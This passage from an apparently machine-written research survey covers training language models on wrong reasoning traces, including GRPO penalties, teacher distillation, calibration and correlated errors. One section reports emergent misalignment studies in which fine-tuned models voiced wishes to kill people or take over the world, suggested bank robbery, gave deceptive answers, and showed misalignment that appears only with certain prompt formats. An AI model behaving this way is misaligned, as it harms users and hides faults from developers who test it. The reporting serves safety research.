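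| Correct traces only | 70.3% | 24.8% | 35.7% | 13.0% |
| Wrong traces only | 68.7% | 1.5% | 36.9% | 0.0% |
| Random rewards | 57.5% | 10.2% | 26.8% | 0.0% |

The models learned nothing from penalties alone on the puzzles. One would expect this if penalties only redistribute probability, because a model that is almost always wrong will mostly move it from one wrong answer to another. However, the experiment seems to have still subtracted the group mean, so all-wrong groups, which must have been very common on SynLogic, would have produced no penalty. Repeating the test with fixed penalties would show whether the failure comes from the method or from the missing penalties.

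The last row also casts doubt on the mathematics results. Random rewards contain no information about which traces are correct, yet on MATH-500 they gave Qwen 60% of the gain that penalties did. Much of the benefit of penalties in Qwen models may therefore come from almost any kind of training. Llama is a cleaner test because random rewards made it worse at mathematics, while penalties alone improved its score by 4.4 points.

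These results help explain how imitation and penalties can both work. In most of the imitation experiments, the wrong traces came from another model and could show the student an approach it rarely used. Penalties apply to the model's own traces and mainly help it choose among approaches it can already use.

### Getting a signal from all-wrong groups

Because a uniform group gives GRPO nothing to compare, a remedy has to bring in some other information. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Retrospection Distillation*, use the content of the failed traces. For each failure, the procedure is:

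1. The model attempts a task, such as a programming problem, and fails.
2. The same model sees only the task and writes a prediction of the pitfalls it might meet.
3. A teacher copy of the model sees the task, the failed trace and the correct answer. It does not write anything, but computes its own next-token probabilities at every position in the prediction.
4. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the teacher's.

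For a group of $G$ failed traces, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SRD}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{l} D\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, f_i, z_{i,<l}) \,\big\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, z_{i,<l})\big),$$

where $z_{i,<l}$ is the prediction up to token $l$, $f_i$ contains the failed trace and the correct answer, and $D$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The researchers add this loss to the GRPO loss with a weight of 0.01.

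In the counting problem, a model might begin its prediction with "Be careful with". A teacher given trace A and the correct answer, 738, should assign a high probability to a warning about counting zero. Training then makes the model more likely to produce that warning from the problem alone. The loss for one trace doesn't depend on the rewards of the others, so the method works equally well when every trace in a group is wrong. At test time, the model doesn't have to write the warning.

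The most direct test used a 2-billion-parameter model on programming problems, where 98% of groups contained only wrong solutions. With GRPO alone, the model's success rate during training ended at 0.0%, compared with 60.6% when the new loss was added. On separate test problems, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 46.2% to 56.3% in mathematics and from 36.9% to 45.2% in programming. A 9-billion-parameter model gained almost 10 points in mathematics but only 2 in programming.

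It's not yet clear how much of the improvement comes from the failed traces. The teacher also sees the correct answer, so its warnings may pass on parts of it. This matters most for the 60.6%, which measures success on the training problems. There is no comparison with a teacher that sees the correct answer but no failed trace. In the larger experiments, the researchers also replaced groups with identical rewards by drawing new ones, so those gains don't measure only the value of rescuing all-wrong groups. The untrained models also scored strangely low. The 9-billion-parameter model solved 19.6% of AIME 2024, less than the 4-billion-parameter model, so some of the improvement may come from learning to use the tools or finish within the length limit.

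Feng and colleagues propose a rival method that needs no teacher and no correct answer beyond the grade. It uses the model's confidence to distinguish between wrong traces. Let $c_i$ be the average probability of the tokens in trace $i$ (a geometric mean). In an all-wrong group, the reward becomes

$$\tilde r_i = -\frac{1}{G}\cdot\frac{c_i}{2c_{\max} - c_i},$$

where $c_{\max}$ is the highest confidence in the group. Suppose four of eight wrong traces have a confidence of 0.8 and the other four 0.5. Their rewards are −0.125 and −0.057, and subtracting the mean gives weights of −0.034 and +0.034. Training therefore makes the less confident wrong traces more likely. This encourages the model to try something else, but there's no guarantee that the alternative is any better.

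The gains are modest. On MATH, the method raised single-attempt accuracy from 54.1% to 56.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 67.1% to 68.6% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The method also changes the weights in mixed groups, though Feng and colleagues report strong improvements from the all-wrong groups alone.

Nan and colleagues use a simpler method, adding an imaginary correct trace when computing the mean and standard deviation of the rewards. If all eight traces are wrong, the rewards are eight 0s and one imaginary 1, with a mean of 0.11, so each wrong trace gets a weight of about −0.35. This improved single-attempt accuracy over GRPO by 0.9 points on AIME 2025 and 0.6 on MATH.

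Sometimes the model only needs more attempts to solve a problem. In *Train Less, Learn More*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) keep sampling on problems where every trace is wrong until one succeeds or the budget runs out, and save computation by dropping surplus traces on other problems. Their method matched or slightly beat GRPO's accuracy with about 48% less computation.

More attempts do little for problems that the model almost never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) adds a few teacher solutions for these problems. In each of three rounds, it fine-tunes the model on solutions to 20 problems near or beyond the limit of what the model can solve in 256 attempts, then continues training with GRPO. Across five models, this raised the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8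 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

### Choosing between penalising, correcting and imitating

The best use of a wrong trace depends mainly on whether one can find the error and whether the model has also produced a correct trace for the problem:

| | A correct trace exists | No correct trace exists |
|---|---|---|
| The error can be located | Penalise the bad step and reinforce a correct solution | Correct the step, then train on the corrected trace |
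| The error cannot be located | Penalise the whole trace, alongside correct ones | Draw more attempts or get a teacher's solution; imitate only if the steps are mostly sound |

The two conditions are related because Setlur and colleagues locate errors by checking which continuations succeed. If none do, every $Q_i$ is 0 and the method finds no errors. Correcting a trace when every trace in the set is wrong therefore requires outside help, such as a person, a stronger model or the output of a failed test.

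Training a model to imitate wrong traces makes most sense when the traces come from a more capable model. Setlur and colleagues rejected training a model to imitate its own wrong traces because that would encourage more errors. Later successes with imitation mostly used another model's traces, so they do not contradict this objection.

Grading mistakes are also more dangerous when training penalizes rejected traces than when it imitates them. A correct trace that was wrongly rejected is still a good example to imitate, but a penalty teaches the model to avoid it. The share of rejected traces that are mislabelled is highest on problems the model usually solves, which is also where GRPO applies its largest penalties. For example, when the checker accepts seven of eight traces, the eighth gets a weight of −2.65.

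## What else a model picks up from wrong solutions

Fine-tuning on wrong traces can raise a model's benchmark scores while making it worse in ways that final answers don't show. The model may write more false statements before reaching a correct answer, estimate less accurately how likely it is to be right, or even start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to mathematics. Studies of wrong traces rarely measure these effects, so most of the evidence comes from related experiments with ordinary distillation (training a student on a teacher's traces) or with answers that a model was asked to get wrong.

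### Better answers, worse steps

Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, checked a student's reasoning step by step before and after distillation:

1. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote two solutions to each of 10,178 medical exam questions, and Qwen3-8B trained on them for three passes.
2. Qwen3-8B answered 1,273 new questions, once with its original weights and once with the new ones.
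3. A program split each solution into steps, and another language model, Kimi-K2.6, graded every step as correct, wrong or uncertain. This judge had the question, the correct answer and one step at a time, with instructions to ignore tone and fluency.

The step error rate is the number of wrong steps divided by the number of wrong and correct steps, leaving out the uncertain ones.

| | Before | After |
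|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, majority vote of 64 | 74.7% | 84.1% |
| Step error rate, all questions | 30.6% | 50.3% |
| Step error rate, 784 questions that both versions answered correctly | 22.1% | 37.5% |

The last row shows that the extra errors did not come only from wrong answers. In one example, both versions choose the correct option, but the distilled one confuses the kidney's ability to dilute urine with its ability to concentrate it.

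The exact percentages depend on the judge, but they rise whichever judge is used. Two clinical experts graded 450 steps without knowing which model wrote them, and each found an increase of about 13 points. The teacher's steps had the lowest error rate, so the student was not simply copying the teacher's errors. It seems to have learned to write like an expert without the knowledge to get every statement right.

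This result concerns distillation in general, not training on wrong traces. Nearly all of the teacher's traces had correct final answers. For 4.3% of them, the teacher had been given the answer and told to reason towards it. Retraining without these traces reduced the average increase in step errors from 16.0 to 11.8 points, so a few forced justifications may add many step errors. However, a weaker teacher with more such traces (11.0%) caused a smaller increase.

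Training on wrong traces would plausibly add even more false steps to a model's reasoning, but the main comparisons of correct and wrong traces didn't check for this. Yu and colleagues found that models trained on the two kinds of trace had nearly identical average scores on tests of general knowledge, science and programming. This makes a large loss of knowledge unlikely, but the tests don't grade the reasoning.

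The medical result may also overstate the danger in mathematics, where a false step is more likely to change the answer. Jiang and colleagues found an increase only from 6.7% to 11.3% on GSM8K, and none on a set of school science questions. A weaker student, Mistral-7B, even made fewer step errors after medical distillation.

A solution can reach the correct answer through invalid steps, especially if it is long. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) uses school problems whose steps a program can check. Among correct answers, the share with an invalid trace rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 31.6% at 23. Sometimes the solution later multiplied the wrong value by zero, so the mistake didn't affect the answer. About half of the invalid traces at 23 operations passed all the simpler checks, and most of these used the wrong inputs in some step.

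### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour that a model learns from narrow training data and shows on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code. The model then expressed a willingness to kill people and a desire to take over the world, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) recount in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.

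Wrong answers can have the same effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Six fields involved practical advice, such as health or car repair, and the other two were mathematics and science. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers from any of these fields made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning it on correct answers did not. A model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

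Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones. This may be partly because the grading excluded absurd responses as incoherent, and models trained on obviously wrong answers gave more of them.

*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed test with mathematics. The researchers had a model write wrong solutions to GSM8K problems, then rewrite them three times, making them more wrong each time. A second model rated how wrong each solution was, and the researchers sorted the solutions into five groups by severity. In one problem, the correct answer is 90% of half of 240, or 108. A solution from the mildest group correctly sets up 120 × 0.90 but gives 110. One from the most extreme group doubles 240 instead of halving it, changes 90% to 10%, and multiplies by 0.5.

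Qwen3.6-27B gave misaligned answers to 4% of unrelated questions after training on the mildest group, and to more than 60% after training on the most extreme group, which caused little loss of general ability. The rate rose with how strongly the original model had preferred the correct answer to the wrong one. The trained model wrote wrong solutions but still gave the correct option a higher probability in multiple-choice questions. The researchers suspect that this inconsistency causes the misalignment.

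Absurd answers are also the least plausible to a model, so this experiment can't separate the two explanations. A second experiment comes closer to separating them by teaching each of 12 false facts in two ways. One set of training answers came from a model told to assert the fact, and the other from a model given a coherent story in which the fact was true. The story version caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Text filters for harmful content flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, so they would not have alerted a developer to either version.

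### Are ordinary wrong traces as dangerous?

The model wrote these solutions to be wrong, whereas ordinary wrong traces are failed attempts at a correct solution. On new problems, the models trained by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues wrote solutions about as wrong as their training data, while students trained on ordinary wrong traces usually became more accurate. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the 60% figure to ordinary wrong traces.

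If the inconsistency explanation is right, wrong traces should be riskier when they come from problems the student usually solves than from problems it never solves. A plausible error on a problem beyond the student's ability should do little harm, while a blatant error on an easy problem should do more. This is a prediction, since the experiments used deliberately wrong answers. They also used short solutions, and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues leave models that reason at length to future work.

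Even for deliberately wrong mathematics, the result depends on the test. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour. If $r$ is the rate of one kind before training and $r'$ the rate afterwards, their score is

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r},$$

the share of the possible increase that actually occurred. One wrong-mathematics dataset produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions most studies use, but its score for deception was 0.31. With a starting rate of 60%, that would mean an increase to about 72%. Some of this may be ordinary error, because the deception test compares answers with a reference. Training on correct answers to the same kinds of prompts had almost no effect, however.

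### When the effect appears

Models differ greatly in how easily they become misaligned. In tests by Domingues and colleagues, the average score across all behaviours and datasets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The near-zero result may come from the training method, since the LoRA adapter changed the attention weights in only 16 of that model's 64 layers. The learning rate was also a fifth of what Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used on the related Qwen3.6-27B.

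Longer training can make misalignment appear. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, and only two became misaligned in both training runs. Misalignment usually appeared after the model had mostly learned the task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. Some experiments with wrong traces train for much longer and don't report testing for misalignment. Tian and colleagues, for example, trained for 20 passes over the data.

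The share of wrong data also matters, but there is no known safe level. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and wrong answers, they first saw misalignment at 25% wrong answers for health advice and 75% for code. They largely reversed the effect of insecure code with about 120 examples of secure code. Such quick recoveries need checking, because in the experiments of *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), apparently immediate realignment was largely due to differences in response length.

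Adding good data can also hide the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on data that was 20% insecure code. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but when the prompt asked for answers formatted as code, 22.3% were misaligned. A model trained on correct and wrong mathematics might likewise give misaligned answers only when a question looks like a mathematics problem, though no one has measured this.

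### Confidence and later training

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), groups answers by confidence and averages the gap:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b \rvert,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. If a model is 90% confident in 100 answers and gets 70 right, its ECE is 0.2. A model that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time has an ECE of 0, even though its confidence doesn't help anyone spot its mistakes. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), gives this model 0.21, where 0 is perfect.

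Fine-tuning can improve or worsen calibration. In the medical audit, expected calibration error (ECE) improved from 0.096 to 0.034 even as the steps got worse, so good calibration doesn't show that the reasoning is sound. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning worsened the Brier score on a test of common misconceptions by 14.7 points in one setting. Calibration can also decline considerably from one pass through the data to the next, according to *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026).

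It is still unclear how training on wrong traces affects calibration. Many wrong traces state a false answer without expressing doubt, which could teach overconfidence. But Tian and colleagues observed less certain next-token predictions after such training, which could mean lower confidence.

Wrong traces can also teach a model when to doubt itself. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that adds a confidence statement to each response, with lower targets for wrong ones. The loss is

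$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reasoning and answer}}^{\text{correct only}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{confidence}}^{\text{all}}, \qquad \beta = 0.5.$$

The model learns to express low confidence in its errors but never trains on the wrong reasoning itself.

The evidence on later reinforcement learning is more direct and mostly reassuring. In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on either correct or wrong traces for puzzles, then trained it with reinforcement learning. On most puzzles, the model improved in much the same way after wrong traces as after correct ones, and on some, wrong traces gave better results than reinforcement learning alone. Traces matched with the wrong problems did harm. These puzzles have exact answers, so grading errors are unlikely to explain the result. But the experiment measured accuracy on a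 small model, and it's unknown whether reinforcement learning would remove or amplify other bad habits.

### Checks before using wrong traces

Ordinary fine-tuning can cause all of these problems, so a developer should test three versions of the model: the original, one trained on correct traces and one trained on wrong traces. The difference between the two trained versions shows what the wrong traces added, as long as the training problems, trace lengths and number of updates match.

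| Check | How to run it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Step audit | Grade single steps on problems that both trained versions answer correctly, without revealing which model wrote them; have a person check a sample | More false steps after training on wrong traces |
| Accuracy on facts | Ask factual questions from other subjects and require written answers, not a choice of options | More false answers |
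| Confidence against accuracy | Record a confidence for every answer and compute ECE and the Brier score at each checkpoint | Either score rises, even if accuracy holds steady |
| Behaviour outside the training domain | Test several kinds of misbehaviour, with ordinary prompts and with prompts that resemble the training data | More harmful or deceptive answers to either kind of prompt |

The prompts for the last check must give the model an opportunity to behave badly. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) points out that an open question about a risky financial decision gives more opportunity than a request to summarise a mathematics passage, which gives little. A developer could ask the financial question but require a worked solution with the conclusion in a box. The test also needs many answers, because the true rate of harmful answers could still be about 1% even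 if none of 300 independent answers is harmful.

If the behaviour check fails, an earlier checkpoint or a lower learning rate may help. Schreiber and Goldstein removed about three quarters of GPT-4o's misalignment by cutting the learning rate to 3% of the original, while keeping 97.7% of its task performance. If the developer adds correct traces instead, prompts that resemble the training data are the most important test, because the misbehaviour may persist only on those prompts.

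## How the benefit changes with the number of wrong solutions

Experiments on combining wrong traces usually use four or eight of them. A larger set contains more correct steps, but the extra traces help an aggregator only if the traces don't all make the same mistake.

### Voting on each step

Suppose a problem has five steps, each with one right and one wrong version. A model gets each step right with probability 0.7, so a fresh solve is correct 16.8% of the time ($0.7^5$). A wrong trace has at least one wrong step, which makes each of its steps a little less reliable:

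$$P(\text{step right} \mid \text{trace wrong}) = \frac{0.7 - 0.7^5}{1 - 0.7^5} \approx 0.64.$$

An aggregator takes $m$ wrong traces and picks the more common version of each step, tossing a coin if there is a tie. With $p = 0.64$ and an even $m$, it gets a step right with probability

$$q_m = \sum_{k > m/2} \binom{m}{k} p^k (1-p)^{m-k} + \frac{1}{2}\binom{m}{m/2} p^{m/2}(1-p)^{m/2}.$$

If the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem with probability $q_m^5$. For eight traces, $q_m$ is 0.78 and $q_m^5$ is 0.29, whereas majority voting on the final answers would score zero.

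The table gives the results for this model and for two variants in which the traces tend to share an error in the fifth step:

| Wrong traces | All steps right 70% of the time | Fifth step right 40% of the time | Fifth step never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 7% | 0% |
| 4 | 17% | 8% | 0% |
| 8 | 29% | 8% | 0% |
| 16 | 49% | 6% | 0% |
| None (fresh solve) | 17% | 10% | 0% |

In the basic version, where every step is right 70% of the time, each doubling of the number of traces raises accuracy by more than the last, but the aggregator needs about four traces to match a fresh solve. The accuracy figures are slightly too high because the steps of a wrong trace can't all be right, so they are not quite independent. The exact figure for two traces is 7%, not 11%.

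The benefit disappears when the model usually makes the same mistake at one step. If it gets the fifth step right only 40% of the time, accuracy rises only slightly as the number of traces grows to eight, then falls, and it never reaches the accuracy of a fresh solve. With more traces, the vote is more likely to pick the most common version of each step, which is wrong for the fifth step. If every trace gets that step wrong, extra traces only increase the aggregator's confidence in the other four.

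Aggregating traces from real problems can be easier or harder than this model suggests. Steps can go wrong in many ways, so a correct step that appears in only 40% of traces can still be the most common version if the errors are scattered. But the aggregator also has to match corresponding steps across traces, and a mistake in one step often changes the numbers in all the later ones.

### From 2 to 16 wrong traces

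Wu and colleagues measured such a curve for TTT-Consolidate, their method of briefly training a model on wrong traces before it answers. They gave Qwen3-1.7B sets of four different sizes containing only wrong traces, and compared the method with three aggregators that read the traces in the prompt. Compute is in units of $10^{14}$ arithmetic operations and includes the operations used to generate the traces.

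| Wrong traces | TTT-Consolidate | Its compute | Untrained model, traces in prompt | Same, after SFT | Same, after reinforcement learning | Compute with traces in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.2% | 2.9 | 4.3% | 2.2% | 1.9% | 2.2 |
| 4 | 23.0% | 5.4 | 3.4% | 3.9% | 1.7% | 4.1 |
| 8 | 23.6% | 10.5 | 5.5% | 3.7% | 2.4% | 7.9 |
| 16 | 26.5% | 20.6 | 4.7% | 6.7% | 0.8% | 15.6 |

TTT-Consolidate did better with two traces than any prompt method did with 16. The untrained model did not clearly improve with more traces, consistent with earlier experiments where a second wrong draft sometimes lowered accuracy further. The aggregator trained with SFT improved slightly. The one trained with reinforcement learning did worst with 16 traces, perhaps because its training prompts had at most 8,192 tokens, while 16 traces of typical length total about 12,000.

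These baselines are weak because the untrained model apparently answered without thinking mode. Given eight wrong traces, it averaged 4.0% on the full set of ten benchmarks without thinking mode and 13.0% with it.

Most of TTT-Consolidate's improvement came from the first few traces. Going from two traces to four added 7.8 points. Going from four to eight added only 0.6 and nearly doubled the compute, and doubling the traces again added 2.9. In the calculation with independent errors, by contrast, each doubling adds more than the last.

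The benefit may have stayed flat between four and eight wrong traces because many of the additional traces repeated the same mistakes. About half of the wrong traces in the eight-trace sets came from one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The makeup of the sets may also have changed with their size, because a question that the source models usually solve may not have 16 wrong traces among its 40.

Chance could also explain both the flat stretch and the rise from 8 traces to 16. Each score is an average over three benchmarks, one of which is GPQA. If another has 30 questions, as several in the study do, one more correct answer on it raises the average by 1.1 points. The curve comes from a single model with 1.7 billion parameters.

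On GPQA, a larger set of wrong traces also makes it easier to find the answer by elimination. Wu and colleagues report that GPQA scores rose by 11.1 as the sets grew. If that figure is in percentage points and covers the whole range of set sizes, the other two benchmarks must have improved by about as much on average, so elimination is unlikely to explain the whole curve.

The sweep also lacks a comparison with equally costly independent attempts. With 16 traces, the procedure uses as much compute as generating about 23.

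A useful next step would be to use the existing traces to plot separate curves for sets whose wrong answers differ and sets whose wrong answers mostly agree. If shared errors cause the flattening, only the curve for the second group should level off early.

### More wrong traces in the training data

When developers train a model permanently, they can vary the number of wrong traces per example or the number in the whole dataset.

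Deng and colleagues varied the number per example. Their method, TrajFusion, joins several attempts at one problem into a single training text. Selected wrong traces come first, each followed by a stock comment that signals a failed attempt, and a correct trace comes last. The student then learns the whole text with the ordinary next-token loss. The number of wrong traces, as a whole number, is

$$k = \min(k_{\max},\ \alpha\, r\, u),$$

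where $r$ is the share of the teacher's traces that are wrong, $u$ is the number of different wrong answers, $\alpha$ is a constant and $k_{\max}$ is a cap. Suppose 8 of 16 traces are wrong and $\alpha$ is 1. If they give four different answers, then $r u = 2$ and the text includes two wrong traces. If they all give the same answer, $r u = 0.5$ and the text includes none.

They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with four different caps:

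| Cap on wrong traces | Average number used | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 72.0% | 39.6% |
| 2 | 1.02 | 72.9% | 41.9% |
| 4 | 1.49 | 74.8% | 44.2% |
| 6 | 1.74 | 74.0% | 44.1% |

Accuracy improved as the cap on incorrect traces rose to four, then stopped improving. This is not strong evidence of a limit, because raising the cap from four to six added only a quarter of a trace per example on average. Few problems had enough varied errors for the higher cap to make a difference.

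A second comparison held the average at 1.13 wrong traces per example and changed only which traces were included. Choosing traces with different wrong answers gave 74.0% on GSM8K and 43.2% on MATH, compared with 72.3% and 40.7% for traces that all reached the most frequent wrong answer. The student trained on varied errors also wrote much shorter solutions, so its gain did not come from writing more. Repeating one error may teach the student to make it, since the loss rewards copying the failed attempts as well as the correct one.

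TrajFusion needs at least one correct trace per problem, and Deng and colleagues dropped problems without one. Their results therefore cover only wrong traces used alongside correct ones, and do not show how many wrong traces would help on problems the teacher never solves.

Yu and colleagues varied the total number of wrong traces in the dataset. They started with 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 5,120 correct traces and added zero, one, two or five wrong traces for each correct one. After 15 passes through the data, Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 20.4% on five mathematics benchmarks with 512 correct traces alone and 26.4% with 2,560 wrong ones added. The benefit shrank as the number of correct traces grew.

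The larger dataset also gave the student six times as many weight updates, so the wrong traces may have helped mainly by providing more training text. Consistent with this, the student scored about 26% after training on more than 20,000 traces of either kind, so it seems to level off there. A student that already has thousands of correct traces is close to that level and has little left to gain. Two controls would show what the wrong traces contribute: training on the 512 correct traces for six times as long, and adding 2,560 correct traces instead of wrong ones.

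### How often models make the same mistake

The value of an extra trace depends on how often errors coincide. Researchers have measured this mostly for different models answering multiple-choice questions.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a question wrong. On one leaderboard with 71 models, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had chosen wrong options at random. On another with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on their errors. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies.

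Newer and more specialised tests show similar agreement. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models and found that wrong answers from different models coincided up to 3.2 times as often as an even spread would predict. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. In most of the vote's errors, therefore, a wrong majority outvoted a correct answer that a good aggregator could still have selected.

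Agreement on final answers is only a rough guide to shared reasoning. Two models can choose the same wrong option for different reasons, especially when there are only three to choose from. Two mathematics traces can share a misconception but give different answers because one also contains an arithmetic error.

A standard formula converts correlation into an effective number of votes. If $N$ votes each have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, their average has variance $\sigma^2(1 + (N-1)\rho)/N$. The same variance would come from

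$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. However large $N$ becomes, this number stays below $1/\rho$. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine models that judged the same texts, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. The last four added only 0.22, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6.

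*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses the effective number to approximate the accuracy of a vote:

$$P(\text{majority right}) \approx \Phi(z), \qquad z = \left(p - 0.5\right)\sqrt{\frac{N_{\text{eff}}}{p - p^2}},$$

where $p$ is the accuracy of one vote and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Applying this to each step of the five-step problem shows what a moderate correlation does. With $p = 0.64$ and $\rho = 0.3$, the aggregator solves the problem about 11%, 13%, 14% and 16% of the time with 2, 4, 8 and 16 wrong traces. Even an unlimited number would give only 17%. With independent errors, 16 traces gave 49%.

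### More samples or more models

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that correlated errors limit the benefit of sampling several models, whereas the limit for repeated samples from one model is how strongly they concentrate on a few answers. Each new sample is drawn independently but from the same distribution, so a vote eventually settles on the model's most common answer.

Suppose a model solves half of its problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and each problem has one tempting wrong answer. Its average accuracy is 50%. Voting over many samples raises accuracy to nearly 100% on the first half and lowers it to nearly 0% on the second, so the average stays at 50%. Across all the problems, the correctness of two samples for the same problem has a correlation of 0.64, entirely because the problems differ in difficulty.

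Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, observed this limit in 13 open models. On GSM8K, one sample was correct 34.3% of the time, and at least one of 30 was correct 54.4% of the time, yet voting barely improved accuracy. Letting the model revise its answer after reading other samples helped much more, but the number of samples hardly mattered. The gain was 26.5 points with one other sample and 26.6 with 29. The prompts asked for an answer before any explanation, so much of the gain probably came from the chance to reason before answering again. Some of the samples were also correct, so the result is only indirect evidence about sets in which every solution is wrong.

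More samples from the same model are worth having when its wrong traces fail in different places, and the first few traces give some indication of whether they do. If four wrong traces have four different answers, another four may well supply missing steps. If all four have the same answer, more samples will probably repeat it, and a trace from another model is a better use of the compute. Harder problems tend to have more varied wrong answers, partly because they produce more wrong traces and a single trace can't show any variety.

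Changing the prompt may not be enough to vary the errors. In *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, assigning a different strategy to each attempt did not fix correlated errors. More attempts can also lower the score when total time is fixed. One model's score fell from 31 with 8 attempts to 26 with 32, because each attempt had less time.

A second model helps most when it gets a step right that the first model always gets wrong. Even then, a vote may not select the correct step. If eight traces from the first model all get the fifth step wrong, eight traces from the second can at best produce a tie. The aggregator has to check the disputed step instead of counting how many traces support each version. Trace quality also matters. In an earlier experiment, gpt-oss-120b did worse when it read a mixture that included traces from weaker models.

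Choosing models that differ from each other slightly reduces wrong majority answers. Tieman and Markou estimated how differently two models write by compressing pairs of their responses to open-ended prompts, correcting for length and character frequency. Groups of five models that scored high on this measure gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally accurate groups. The measure needs no graded answers, so a researcher could use it to choose source models before collecting wrong traces.

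Near-total agreement on an answer marked wrong can also mean that the reference answer is wrong, in which case more traces won't help. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models failed. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same option, and for six of the seven, the reference answer was wrong or more than one option was correct.

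## Weak-to-strong generalisation when the teacher's solutions are wrong

Whether errors repeat or vary also matters when a small model teaches a larger one. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a strong model trains on a weaker model's imperfect outputs and ends up better than its teacher. Most research uses labels, such as yes or no, instead of written solutions, but it has produced a standard measure and several theories that also apply to wrong traces.

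### The original experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper from OpenAI, used small models as a stand-in for people. Humans may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, and researchers can already study a small model supervising a large one. The experiment has three steps:

1. A small pretrained model trains on correct labels and becomes the teacher. It then labels new examples, making some mistakes.
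2. A large pretrained model, the student, trains on the teacher's labels.
3. Another copy of the large model trains on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from teacher to ceiling that the student covers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{A_{\text{student}} - A_{\text{teacher}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{teacher}}}.$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling model 84%, the PGR is 12/24, or 0.5. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would have a PGR of 0.

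$R$, the share of the gain retained, instead uses the student's own accuracy before training as its baseline. If the large model in this example already scored 72% with a good prompt, then the teacher's labels added nothing and $R$ is 0, but the PGR is still 0.5.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude:

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | What raised it |
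|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks with two possible answers | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Reinforcing the student's confidence in its own predictions (from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap) |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, over 40% for some small gaps | Passing the labels through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Training on the replies first, without the preferences (roughly 10 to 20 points more) |

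Recovery was worst on preference prediction, the task closest to practical use because developers use these predictions to train chatbots. On chess, the only task in which the student had to write an answer instead of choosing between two, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap.

### Near-complete recovery by AI researchers

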